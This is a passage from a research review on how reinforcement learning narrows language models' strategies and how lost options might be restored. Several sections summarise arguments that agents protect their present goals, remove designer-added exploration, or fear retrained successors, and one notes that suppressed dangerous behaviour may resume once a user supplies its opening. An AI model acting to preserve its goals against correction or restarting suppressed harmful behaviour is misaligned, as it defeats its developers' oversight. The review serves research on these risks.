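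This argument depends on p being a belief, but the narrowing measured in language models is a fall in the probability of producing an output. A model might rarely write a certain kind of solution and still rate it as promising if asked. Such an agent has a motive to try it. The argument from motive therefore applies only where narrowing has affected the agent's estimates as well as its habits.

In ordinary cases, patience makes an agent more willing to explore. An agent with discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so an improvement of 1 per step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 1,000 at γ = 0.999 and 100,000 at γ = 0.99999. The more patient agent would run the test in the example, since its expected gain is 0.1. Leike and Hutter see discounting as the underlying reason that ideal agents explore too little, because an agent that discounts the future has to start collecting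 reward before it has learned much.

Greater patience does not free an agent with a dogmatic prior. The agent is avoiding the loss of all future reward, so c grows with 1/(1 − γ), as G does, and raising γ does not change which is larger.

### Why an agent would protect its present goals

Besides lacking a reason to look for an option, the agent may have a reason to avoid it if the option belongs to goals the agent no longer has. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves and to represent their goals as utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about that paper, Omohundro explains that such a system would protect its utility function because it would judge any proposed change by its present goals. An agent that loves books would refuse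 to acquire the goal of burning them, because it would then work against what it now wants.

In one of the few exceptions Omohundro allows, the utility function takes up a lot of storage and the agent deletes parts it believes it will never use. Omohundro thinks this unlikely, but it shows how an agent could narrow its own goals by mistake while trying to serve them. If the agent turned out to be wrong, its remaining goals would give it no reason to restore the deleted parts.

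Goal preservation gives an agent no reason to reject a method it has lost. An agent that wants to win at chess would welcome an opening it had forgotten, because the opening would help it win. The argument from goal preservation is therefore stronger for lost values than for lost skills, and the experiments on language models mostly concern skills.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). In their model, an agent chooses at each step an action and the policy or utility function it will use next, with no limit on what it can change. How it uses this ability depends on how it evaluates the future.

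A "hedonistic" agent scores future events with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it does best by adopting a function that gives everything the top score. In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it do this, and then has no reason to play well. An "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function but overlooks that a modified successor would act differently. It is indifferent between changing itself and staying as it is, so it may damage itself by accident.

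A "realistic" agent judges outcomes by its current utility function and also predicts how its successor would act. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is also optimal, by the original utility function, in the situations the agent actually reaches. Their theorem covers all optimal policies, including those that break ties arbitrarily, whereas an earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) covered agents that modify themselves only for a strict improvement.

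On this account, self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent evaluates the future realistically. But harm is judged by the agent's original utility function and its own beliefs, so an agent whose beliefs are too narrow will preserve that narrowness. Everitt and colleagues add that exploration usually lowers expected reward as the agent calculates it, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. If a designer adds random trials to correct under-exploration, the agent has a motive to remove them.

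The theorem also assumes perfect optimization. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, let the agent accept choices that fall short of the best by up to ε. An error that small today can conceal a much larger loss later, because discounting shrinks the later loss. In the worst case, the value lost after t steps is

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

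With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss grows from 0.01 to its maximum of 100 in about 920 steps. This is the worst case for an agent that can change anything about itself and cannot be corrected by anyone.

An agent that optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs does not deteriorate in this way. Its worst-case loss stays constant over time because it keeps choosing what is best according to its beliefs. That loss can still be large: for a belief error of 0.01 and the same discount factor, Tětek and colleagues' formula gives about 99.5 out of 100.

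An agent might fear what it would become if it retrained itself to recover lost options. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an improved version of an AI system might pursue different goals, which gives the system the same reason to fear it that people have to fear powerful AI. Even a successor with the same goal may be a threat. If each system gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two become competitors.

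If Salib is right, c should include this danger, which makes a wide search for lost options less attractive than trying a single method. The argument is weaker for a system that knows how to keep its successor's goals aligned with its own. Salib therefore says the outcome depends on whether AI systems learn to recognise the danger before or after they learn to improve themselves, and on when they learn to remove it.

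### Choosing before the narrowing and choosing after it

These arguments describe an agent that is already narrow. An agent that still has its options may reason differently. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that its task will change in a way that makes a currently useless option worth 1,000 units of reward, and that keeping the option means giving up 1 unit. The expected benefit is 10 units, so it keeps the option. If narrowing then lowers its estimate of that chance to one in a million, the expected benefit falls to 0.001 units and the agent no longer has reason to keep the option.

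Whether the earlier agent should try to constrain the later one depends on why the estimate fell. If the later agent has learned something, the earlier one has no grounds for overruling it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that a Bayesian agent cannot predict which way its beliefs will move, because if it could, it would already have moved them. So if an agent can foresee that training will push a good option's estimated value towards zero, it knows that the change will not be a response to evidence, and it has good reason to protect the option as far as its storage allows.

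The theorem about realistic agents therefore implies that, before the narrowing, the agent would refuse to become a successor that misses valuable options, but that afterwards it would protect its narrower outlook.

But it offers no protection against narrowing that comes from ordinary learning. Everitt and colleagues do not count the changes a standard learning algorithm makes as self-modifications. In their framework, a learning agent follows a single policy throughout, which specifies its response to each possible history. The model also cannot choose whether to accept an RLVR update, so an agent with every reason to keep its options could still lose them in training.

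### Keeping every possibility open

One reply to the worry is to build agents that give every genuine possibility a probability above zero, a requirement philosophers call regularity. This removes the problem of zero priors and lets ordinary evidence revive a doubted hypothesis, in the modest amounts shown in the table. But AIXI satisfies the requirement, and the dogmatic prior still traps it. Ordinary updating also violates regularity as soon as the agent treats an observation as certain.

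The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a way of updating that avoids such certainty. Let the possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on cover every case without overlapping. Experience changes their probabilities from p(Eᵢ) to q(Eᵢ), and the new probability of any proposition A is

q(A) = Σ p(A|Eᵢ) · q(Eᵢ),

where p(A|Eᵢ) is the probability of A given that Eᵢ is true.

According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, the most familiar occasions for using this rule are when we partly see or partly remember something. The rule applies only when the experience leaves the conditional probabilities p(A|Eᵢ) unchanged.

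For example, an agent might think a method is 90% likely to work in general if it passed a test and 10% likely if it failed. Before the agent sees the result, it considers a pass and a fail equally likely, so it gives the method a 50% chance of working. A blurred sensor reading then lowers the probability of a pass to 5%, and the method's chance of working drops to 14%. If the agent later learns that the sensor was faulty and returns the probability of a pass to 50%, the method's chance also returns to 50%. If the agent had treated the failure as certain, the probability of a pass would have dropped to zero and stayed there.

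Jeffrey's rule thus makes an update reversible, but it does not specify when to reverse one. The agent needs a new experience to prompt the reversal, and a narrowed agent may not seek one. The agent must also have kept its 90% estimate for the case it had almost dismissed. The rule cannot restore a case whose probability is already zero, because p(A|Eᵢ) has no ordinary definition when p(Eᵢ) is zero.

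### Exploring for its own sake

Making the agent explore even when it estimates that exploring is the worse choice deals directly with the missing experience. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends this for AIXI and gives Thompson sampling as an example. An agent using Thompson sampling picks an environment at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one.

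For the dogmatic agent with ε = 0.01, about one pick in a hundred would be an environment other than the hell it believes in, and the agent could then depart from its policy. If it received any reward afterwards, it would know that ν was false. The method helps less when the probabilities are very small. An agent that assigns a probability of one in a million to the environments where an option is best will choose that option for this reason about once in a million picks.

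Other methods look for information directly. Cohen and colleagues describe BayesExp, an agent that explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and lowers the threshold over time. Because it explores for information rather than reward, it may try an option that fails the p·G > c test. In any computable environment, its average shortfall from the best available reward goes to zero.

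That guarantee is weak because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current position. An agent caught in a trap, a state with no way out and no reward, counts as optimal because no policy could do better there. Leike and Hutter therefore object to using the guarantee as a standard of good behaviour. They add that BayesExp must sometimes take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

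Cohen and colleagues show that the objection is serious. They consider agents that are certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment, and assume that no course of action in the agent's actual environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so any event it repeatedly has some minimum chance of causing will eventually happen, unless it loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then with probability 1 the agent either destroys itself or ends up incapacitated.

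Much of reinforcement-learning theory avoids this conclusion by assuming ergodicity, which means that every state remains reachable from every other. An agent can then recover from any mistake, and it can explore to reopen one option without risking the others. A language model attempting mathematics problems is close to this situation, because a wrong answer uses only a little computation and the next attempt starts afresh. An agent acting in the outside world may not get another attempt. Its reluctance to explore could come from narrowing or from a correct judgement that exploring would lead to a state it couldn't leave, and it cannot always find out which without exploring.

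Cohen and colleagues propose that the agent leave exploration to someone who knows the dangers. Their agent, Mentee, sometimes hands control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both the mentor and earlier agents designed to explore everything. But the proof does not guarantee performance above the mentor's level, so an option that the mentor never uses could stay lost.

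## The case that the options are still there but no longer started

An agent that no longer produces a solution may still be able to carry it out, and may only have stopped taking the first step. If so, it could regain the solution more easily than the arguments about slow learning and missing motives suggest. It would not have to relearn it, because anything that supplied the first step could bring back the rest.

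Zhou and Li tested this idea on Countdown, where a program can list every solution and therefore every first step that leads to one. Their results support it well for solutions the model once used fairly often, but much less well for others.

### Starting a solution and finishing it

In a Countdown problem, the player must reach a target using each of three or four given numbers exactly once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and another is 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Both begin with "4 ×", so they belong to the same entrance family, which Zhou and Li define by the first number and the operator after it. Across 150 test problems, their solver program found 379 families with at least one solution, or about 2.5 per problem.

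The chance of solving a problem through family b is

P(solve through b) = P(start with b) × P(finish correctly, given b).

The first factor is access and the second is execution. Suppose a model starts with "4 ×" in 10% of its attempts and finishes 40% of those correctly. Training cuts the first figure to 0.1% and raises the second to 50%. The chance of a solution that starts this way drops from 4% to 0.05% per attempt, and the chance of seeing one in 64 attempts drops from 93% to 3%. The model would still finish correctly half the time if someone else wrote "4 ×", although anyone counting its solutions would conclude that it had lost the method.

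Zhou and Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a KL penalty. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and drew 320 attempts per problem from each. Coverage here refers to valid solutions, not problems.

| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
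| Step 25 | 0.005 | 0.218 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 75 | 0.129 | 0.482 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

The base model rarely followed the required answer format, so coverage rose at first. Zhou and Li measure the narrowing from step 50, when the formatting had become reliable. From there to step 275, pass@1 rose between five- and sixfold while coverage fell by two-thirds. (Their text describes the rise in pass@1 as more than fiftyfold, but that fits only a start at step 25.)

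The model also stopped solving some problems altogether, but this does not explain the whole drop in coverage. On the 58 problems it solved at both steps, coverage still fell from 0.564 to 0.286. A public series of checkpoints trained with GRPO narrowed in the same way. Its pass@1 rose from 0.121 to 0.429 on 135 problems, while its coverage fell from 0.467 to 0.268.

### Where the probability went

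To find which part of a solution had become unlikely, Zhou and Li took 1,530 valid solutions written by the solver and recorded the probability the model gave each token at steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, the log-probability fell by an average of 4.50 per token up to the first operator, which makes a typical token about 90 times less likely, and by 0.28 per token after it, a factor of about 1.3. The fall was 16 times larger up to the first operator than after it, and 11 times larger in the GRPO series. The biggest drop was on the token for the first number, which largely determines the family.

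The per-token figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast because an opening contains only a few tokens. Summed over all tokens, the log-probability fell by 8.50 before the first operator and by 3.06 after it, a ratio of less than three. The solver's phrasing was also unlike the model's. Even at step 25, the model gave the first-number token a probability of roughly 1 in 5,000, so part of the shift may reflect wording rather than the choice of solution.

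A more direct test is to supply an opening and see whether the model can finish. Zhou and Li added a short line such as "Let me try: 4 *" and left the rest of the arithmetic to the model. For each problem, they tested the one or two families with the most solutions. At step 275, the model reached a solution in the chosen family at a rate of 0.018 without the line and 0.212 with it. For the late GRPO checkpoint, the rate rose from 0.104 to 0.188.

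Some of this increase is automatic, since supplying an opening sets access to 1, and even a model that was bad at finishing would gain. Comparisons with random arithmetic and with an earlier training step give a better idea of how much skill remained. Once the opening is fixed, only 0.070 of the possible continuations reach the target, so the trained model did about three times as well as random arithmetic. At step 50, with the same help, its completion rate was only 0.113. Over 359 matched families, completion improved by 0.107 between the two steps, while the model's own choice of openings became more concentrated.

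The families that disappeared from the model's own attempts are a stricter test. The model had started each of 28 families in at least 5% of its attempts at step 50, but in none of 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied the openings, its completion rate was 0.529 at step 275, against 0.475 at step 50. With only 28 families, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.080 to a gain of 0.190. A large loss of skill is therefore unlikely, even though the model started none of these solutions in the attempts sampled at step 275.

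The result was much weaker for a broader set of 276 families that the model never started, drawn from a separate pool of problems. When given an opening from this set, the model completed it only 8.7% of the time. The model had kept its ability on openings it once used fairly often, but it may never have had much ability on many of the others.

Execution probably survived partly because every family uses the same arithmetic. The model kept practicing that arithmetic during training through the openings it still chose.

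### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

When Zhou and Li divided the change in the model's chance of solving a problem between access and execution, they attributed 65.5% to better execution and 34.5% to changes in access. Training thus made the model better at finishing solutions but reduced the number of ways it started them.

*Select and Improve* (2026) independently divides the gains from reinforcement learning into selecting a strategy and improving it. In its experiments, models first learned to reason forwards, backwards or both ways, and then underwent reinforcement learning on harder problems. Accuracy levelled off at about 60% for the forward-only model and 50% for the backward-only one, because neither had another strategy to select. The model with both strategies succeeded by choosing better between them.

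*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a theory of how a model can seem unable to carry out a strategy when it has only stopped choosing it. In the limit of a very small KL penalty, reinforcement learning suppresses some strategies and keeps the base model's relative preferences among the rest. For example, suppose the base model uses strategies A, B and C 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and training removes C. The model then uses A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%, so it always fails on a new task that only C can solve. In this theory, training has not made the model worse at carrying out C, so if it chose C as often as before, it would succeed as often as before.

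### Attempts to reopen the openings

If the loss is mostly at the start, methods that change how the model starts should recover more than other methods. Zhou and Li compared seven methods on 100 problems, with 64 attempts per problem. They had chosen the settings on 50 other problems.

Three of the methods need no earlier checkpoint. One prompts the model to use a different valid method, another forces a different first operator, and the third raises the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0. The other four combine the later checkpoint with the one from step 50. Logit mixing blends the two checkpoints' scores for the next token, either during the reasoning or only in the final answer. Layer interpolation averages the two checkpoints' weights in layers 20 to 28, in the second half of the network. Checkpoint sampling takes half the attempts from each checkpoint.

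| Method | pass@1 | Change in pass@1 (95% interval) | Coverage | Change in coverage (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 275, unchanged | 0.278 | – | 0.111 | – |
| Asking for a different method | 0.282 | +0.004 (−0.008 to 0.016) | 0.125 | +0.014 (0.000 to 0.038) |
| Forcing a different operator | 0.286 | +0.008 (−0.058 to 0.074) | 0.104 | −0.007 (−0.017 to 0.002) |
| Logit mixing, answer only | 0.269 | −0.009 (−0.016 to −0.003) | 0.105 | −0.006 (−0.015 to 0.000) |
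| Temperature 1.0 | 0.264 | −0.014 (−0.026 to −0.004) | 0.127 | +0.016 (0.007 to 0.027) |
| Logit mixing, reasoning | 0.277 | −0.002 (−0.020 to 0.018) | 0.124 | +0.013 (0.004 to 0.026) |
| Layer interpolation | 0.305 | +0.026 (−0.009 to 0.065) | 0.152 | +0.041 (0.020 to 0.069) |
| Checkpoint sampling | 0.161 | −0.117 (−0.156 to −0.081) | 0.211 | +0.100 (0.059 to 0.147) |

Layer interpolation raised coverage from the narrowed model's 0.111 to 0.152, a 37% increase, with no detectable loss of accuracy. The gain of 0.041 is about 18% of the 0.226 that coverage had lost in training since step 50. This comparison is rough because Zhou and Li measured the loss with 320 attempts per problem and the gain with 64. Checkpoint sampling recovered more, but half of its attempts came from a far less accurate model.

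Forcing the operator failed even though it changed the opening. Zhou and Li think the model needs the beginning of a workable calculation, not merely a different symbol. Further tests support this. Supplying only the first number, or a general plan, did not improve completion in the chosen family, while supplying a complete first calculation helped about as much as supplying the first number and operator together.

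The table gives less support to their general claim that surface changes fail and internal ones succeed. Mixing the checkpoints' scores during reasoning gained slightly less coverage than raising the temperature did, though it preserved accuracy better. Higher temperatures recovered much more. In a separate test with 320 attempts per problem, Zhou and Li raised the temperature to 2.0 and excluded any token less than 5% as likely as the most likely one. Coverage rose from 0.108 to 0.194 and pass@64 from 0.377 to 0.467, while accuracy (pass@1) fell from 0.284 to 0.238. This test used only the narrowed model, so the model could still produce some of the missing solutions when sampled differently.

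Dividing the attempts among openings also worked without an earlier checkpoint. Zhou and Li gave each workable opening an equal number of attempts. At step 275, this raised coverage by 0.077 over ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens, on the 128 problems where they could make the comparison. At step 50 it made no difference, as one would expect if the model was still producing a good range of openings by itself.

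### Training that keeps more openings

A model can learn to solve Countdown without losing so many openings. Zhou and Li trained other copies of the GRPO series' starting model to imitate between one and eight worked solutions per problem. Coverage rose with the number of solutions, from 0.471 with one to 0.766 with eight. One copy trained on four solutions per problem reached a coverage of 0.709 and a pass@1 of 0.333. The late GRPO checkpoint had a higher pass@1, 0.429, but a coverage of only 0.268.

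The imitation-trained models had an advantage because a solver had shown them the alternatives. The breadth they gained was also fragile. When Zhou and Li continued training the four-solution model with GRPO, the average entropy of its responses fell to 0.085 nats by the last 100 of 500 steps. They did not report its coverage afterwards, and low entropy alone does not prove that the model had lost the solutions.

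Nobody can list every solution to a mathematics problem, so they instead measured the variety of the first calculation, using its entropy averaged over six benchmarks. Direct RLVR on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered this entropy from 1.063 to 0.744 as pass@1 rose from 0.379 to 0.510. OLMo-3, an open model of the same size, went through imitation training, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RLVR. After these three stages, its pass@1 was 0.447, 0.508 and 0.613 respectively, while this entropy stayed within a narrow range (1.189, 1.269 and 1.137).

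One school-level word problem, which asks how many cookies someone baked last year given how many are left this year, shows the difference. The Qwen base model worked backwards from the remaining cookies in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After direct RLVR, it never did so in 64 attempts, although it still got the right answer. OLMo-3 worked backwards in 6 of 64 attempts after RLVR. The two model families differ in their data and much else, so the comparison does not show which part of OLMo-3's training preserved its openings.

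### Signs of the same pattern in other models

Alternatives that are missing from a model's output may still be present inside it. A language model normally chooses its next token using only the last of its layers. In *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training*, Tan, Parascandolo and colleagues (2026) also read out next-token probabilities from earlier layers. In one reasoning model, the last layer typically gave its first choice more than 90% of the probability, while intermediate layers spread the probability much more widely. In several recent reasoning models, raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, up to 0.6 no longer improved the chance of at least one success over repeated attempts. It still did in an otherwise similar model without the extra reasoning training.

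Latent Exploration Decoding takes the last layer's few most likely tokens and adds up the probabilities that the last several layers give them. It samples from the combination of layers with the highest entropy, mainly when the last layer's prediction is uncertain. On one competition problem, the last layer strongly favoured "actually" as the next word, while the earlier layers still gave some probability to "wait". Choosing "wait" led the model to re-examine the problem and solve it.

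The average gains were small, at 0.61 percentage points on pass@1 and 1.03 on pass@16 over five models and six benchmarks. QwQ-32B, an older model whose last layer had not collapsed, gained nothing on pass@16. In language models generally, intermediate layers give less certain predictions than the last layer, so their entropy may partly reflect the normal process of computing a token, regardless of what training removed. The method also cannot recover a token that the last layer has excluded from its shortlist.

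Openings had a larger effect in a study of theorem proving. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and a tactic is a Lean command that performs a step of a proof. In *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, Burton (2026) tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL on 244 theorems. Ordinary sampling proved 42 of them, whether it made 32 or 64 attempts at each. For 120 theorems, every recorded attempt began with the same tactic.

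Burton then used the same list of 15 openings, one of them blank, for every theorem. In the main run, the number of proofs found with 16 attempts rose from 38 to 55, and the average gain over three runs was 12.3. Rewording the instructions didn't change the total, and adding irrelevant comments reduced it to 25. In 21 of 24 new proofs, the model had to add substantial steps to the opening tactics. Most of the gain came from theorems that other provers usually solved, as one would expect if the model had the skill but started badly.

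However, Burton's baseline was unusually weak. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) reported that the same model proved 51.6% of these theorems with 128 attempts, against 17.2% with 64 in Burton's test. Its test used a higher temperature, allowed longer proofs and had the model reason before each step. The fixed openings may therefore have corrected a poor test setup as well as a narrowed policy. With the openings, a prover trained only by imitation proved 10 fewer theorems on average, but it started from a much higher score, which Burton accepts could explain the difference.

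The setup matters even more for the base model. Burton found that it proved nothing, with or without the openings, and concluded that reinforcement learning had created both the ability to prove theorems and the collapse. But the developers' base model proved nearly a third of the theorems when the prompt contained three example proofs. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes a similar effect in reasoning, where a base model can do nearly as well as the version trained with reinforcement learning once someone chooses the first two tokens of its answer. So even before any narrowing, a model can seem to lack an ability only because nothing starts it.

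Drawing more samples is a poor substitute for supplying a new opening, even in much stronger systems. d'Aliberti and colleagues drew 512 answers per problem from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On programming problems with several hundred known solutions on average, the answers contained between one and four distinct solutions. The team did not supply openings to this model, so the results don't show whether it can carry out the solutions it never produced.

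### Steps that disappear from the reasoning

A model can also stop starting some kinds of reasoning after the first step. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles and tested it on hard mathematics. They labelled each stretch of its reasoning by purpose, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking from a failed approach. Training the model to imitate worked puzzle solutions made hypotheses and backtracking more common. Reinforcement learning then cut hypotheses by 70% and backtracking by 80% on the mathematics problems, and both by at least 95% on the training puzzles.

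Abandoning an approach helps little when the first one usually works, as it increasingly did on the puzzles. It matters more on hard mathematics, where the first approach often fails. Yet the chance of solving a mathematics problem within 32 attempts rose from 16% at the start to 23% after imitation and 29% after reinforcement learning. The model had become better at carrying out long calculations, and this outweighed the harm from abandoning approaches less often.

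A second run gave extra reward to correct answers whose reasoning had low probability under a frozen copy of the imitation-trained model. It reached 36%. Backtracking was at its earlier level, and hypotheses were at about 60% of theirs. Maniparambil and colleagues say the bonus restored these steps, but the run started from the imitation-trained model, before reinforcement learning had suppressed anything, so the bonus prevented a loss rather than reversing one.

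The steps also explain only part of the improvement. On the 16 problems that only the second run solved, patterns of hypothesizing and backtracking appeared in 3 of 24 successful attempts and 8 of 488 failures. These patterns were more common in the successful attempts, but most successful attempts didn't include them.

### Where a supplied opening is not enough

In Zhou and Li's main tests, the openings came from a solver that already knew which ones could work. A narrowed agent would have to find them itself. Countdown makes this fairly easy, because four numbers and four operators allow at most 16 openings. An agent could try them all and check the answers with a verifier, which would take about six times as many attempts as trying only the workable ones. Most tasks don't have such a short list of openings. Burton's tactics are closer to what an agent could use, since the same 15 openings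 were used for every theorem, but a person had selected them.

Some losses were also harder to recover. The model solved 33 problems at step 50 that it could no longer solve at step 275, and it still solved none of them when Zhou and Li drew 2,048 attempts for each. By contrast, it solved all 33 comparison problems within 64 attempts.

Inserting a workable opening into failed attempts at the lost problems led to a solution in the chosen family 17.6% of the time, about four times the rate expected from random arithmetic. But restarting the attempt without any arithmetic hint produced some valid solution 11.7% of the time, compared with 22.7% with a workable opening. At step 275, none of the model's unaided attempts at these problems contained a readable answer, so part of the difficulty was producing an answer at all. Zhou and Li allowed 1,024 tokens in training but only 256 in this evaluation,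 so some attempts may have run out of tokens.

The sampling settings may matter too. The model solved 58 of the 150 problems at the usual temperature. At the highest temperature its pass@64 was 0.467, which means it solved at least 70. It therefore regained the ability to solve at least 12 problems without a solver or an earlier checkpoint, and some of the 33 may be among them.

Longer problems leave more room for mistakes after the opening. Zhou and Li gave the models partly completed Countdown solutions and varied how much arithmetic remained. The late checkpoint's advantage over the early one shrank as the remaining work grew. On two mathematics benchmarks, they supplied first calculations that the base model had used but the RLVR model had not in 64 attempts. The RLVR model still reached the right answer 85.0% of the time on the easier benchmark and 71.3% on the harder one. It could have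 accepted the supplied calculation and then returned to its usual method, so these figures are weaker evidence that the old methods survived.

The trained models do seem to have failed at carrying out solutions to most of Yang's collapsed problems, since they could not finish them even when continuing from the base model's correct reasoning. Much of the narrowing in Countdown, where only a few steps follow the opening, happens because models no longer start certain solutions, but that cannot explain the failures on Yang's problems.

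### Suppressed behaviour and erased behaviour

A behaviour is suppressed if the model can still carry it out once something starts it, and erased if it cannot. The difference matters just as much when developers remove a behaviour on purpose. For example, they use reinforcement learning to stop models from giving dangerous instructions, then test whether the models still give them. If the training mainly made a model less likely to start giving such instructions, it could pass the test and still give them when a user supplies the opening.

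The learning rule for a bandit gives a reason to expect this. The rule rarely revives a good option that has become rare, and it likewise does little more to a bad one. A model that no longer starts an unwanted behaviour produces no examples for the training to penalize, so the later steps of that behaviour may stay largely intact. Updates on other tasks can still change those steps, because a language model uses the same parameters for everything.

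The Countdown results suggest that the outcome would depend on the behaviour's history. Given an opening, the model completed the solution 52.9% of the time for families it had once used fairly often, but only 8.7% of the time for the broader set. By analogy, a behaviour that was common before its removal should be easier to restart than one the model had barely learned. It should also be easier to restart if its later steps use skills the model still practises, as every Countdown family uses the same arithmetic. The analogy is imperfect because the Countdown training never penalized a correct solution for belonging to a particular family, whereas safety training targets the unwanted behaviour directly.

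This means that an agent trying to regain its options may not be able to choose which ones return, because layer interpolation moves a model's weights back towards an earlier state without selecting among behaviours. If the earlier model had both useful solutions that training lost by accident and harmful behaviour that developers later suppressed, the same step could bring back both.

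## The case that recovery depends on something saved from before the narrowing

Layer interpolation worked on Countdown because Zhou and Li still had the checkpoint from step 50. Most successful recoveries in language models also use an anchor, meaning a source of wider behaviour that does not come from the narrowed policy. The anchor may be the base model's weights, an earlier checkpoint, a file of old answers or a separate teacher. If recovery always needs an anchor, these experiments show that people can restore options to an agent, but not that the agent could restore them itself.

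The theory of KL penalties gives the clearest reason to think that the anchor matters.

### One penalty with two references

Dang and colleagues proved that an agent with several equally good arms ends up using only one. They also proved that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good arms instead end up in the same proportions as in the reference policy π0.

The proof takes a few lines. At convergence, no small change in the logits improves the objective, which requires the quantity

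r_a − β log(π_a/π0_a)

to be equal for all arms. The good arms have equal rewards, so π_a/π0_a must also be equal for all of them.

Suppose the base model chooses A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50%, where A and B are good and C is bad, and training has produced the collapsed policy from the earlier three-option example. The table shows the best policy at β = 0.2 when the reference is the base model and when it is the collapsed policy.

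| Reference | Reference probabilities (A, B, C) | Best policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.596, 0.397, 0.007 |
| Collapsed policy | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 0.999, 0.001, less than 0.00001 |

As β shrinks, the first row approaches 0.6 and 0.4. In the second row, B stays at about one in a thousand for any β. Both rows use the same objective, rewards and algorithm, so the difference comes entirely from the reference.

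The starting point of the training does not appear in the condition for convergence. A collapsed policy that trains with the base model as its reference therefore heads for the first row. With the penalty, the learning rule for a logit becomes

dθ_a/dt = π_a[(r_a − r̄) − β(log(π_a/π0_a) − KL(π‖π0))].

For the collapsed policy, B's logit now rises by about 0.0013 per unit of time, compared with 0.000001 under plain reward, while A's logit falls. B's odds against A, which were falling under plain reward, rise by roughly 40% in the first hundred units of time.

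The option's probability still multiplies the expression, so a rarer option returns more slowly. A real training run also estimates the penalty from the model's own attempts, so the part of the correction that acts on B is applied only when the model produces B. This is why Zhou warned that such an anchor cannot act on a solution that has stopped appearing.

The theorem also implies that, among the good arms, the trained policy can be no more varied than its reference. Dang and colleagues conclude that training should start from a varied policy.

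### Averaging weights with an earlier copy

Dang and colleagues also tested a direct repair. They trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, to imitate worked solutions to mathematics problems, and saved checkpoints over ten passes through the data. Accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. They then averaged each weight of a late checkpoint with the same weight in the checkpoint from the end of the first pass:

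w = ½·w_early + ½·w_late.

The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and was more accurate on a single attempt than the late checkpoint. When the team picked one answer from many attempts, by majority vote or with a scoring model, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better on a standard mathematics test. Reinforcement learning also reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than when it started from either the early or the late checkpoint.

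Continued imitation pushed the models towards solving some problems nearly always and others almost never, which lowers pass@k even as average accuracy rises. Raising the sampling temperature made success more even across problems but lowered average accuracy. Mixing in the early weights made success more even while raising average accuracy, so pass@k improved too. No temperature tested on Gemma, at any checkpoint, matched the pass@k of the final averaged model.

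Most of this collapse came from supervised training, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. Zhou and Li's layer interpolation recovered a much smaller share of what had been lost in a model narrowed by reinforcement learning, and it recovered less than high-temperature sampling did.

The late checkpoint could also solve more problems than ordinary sampling showed. At the end of its imitation training, Qwen-2.5-0.5B produced a right answer within two samples about 55% of the time. If it had given its two most probable distinct answers instead, one of them would have been right 73% of the time. This improvement doesn't require earlier weights, but finding the most probable answers takes many samples.

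Fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions but suppresses some of the useful variety it had after pretraining. In *Hindsight Merging*, Veselovsky, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) applied weight averaging to general assistants, blending the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of a previous checkpoint. The merged models still followed instructions well, and their pass@10 on a coding benchmark was 20–50% higher than that of the instruction-tuned models. This comparison doesn't show how much of the original variety came back.

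### Restoring the ability to learn

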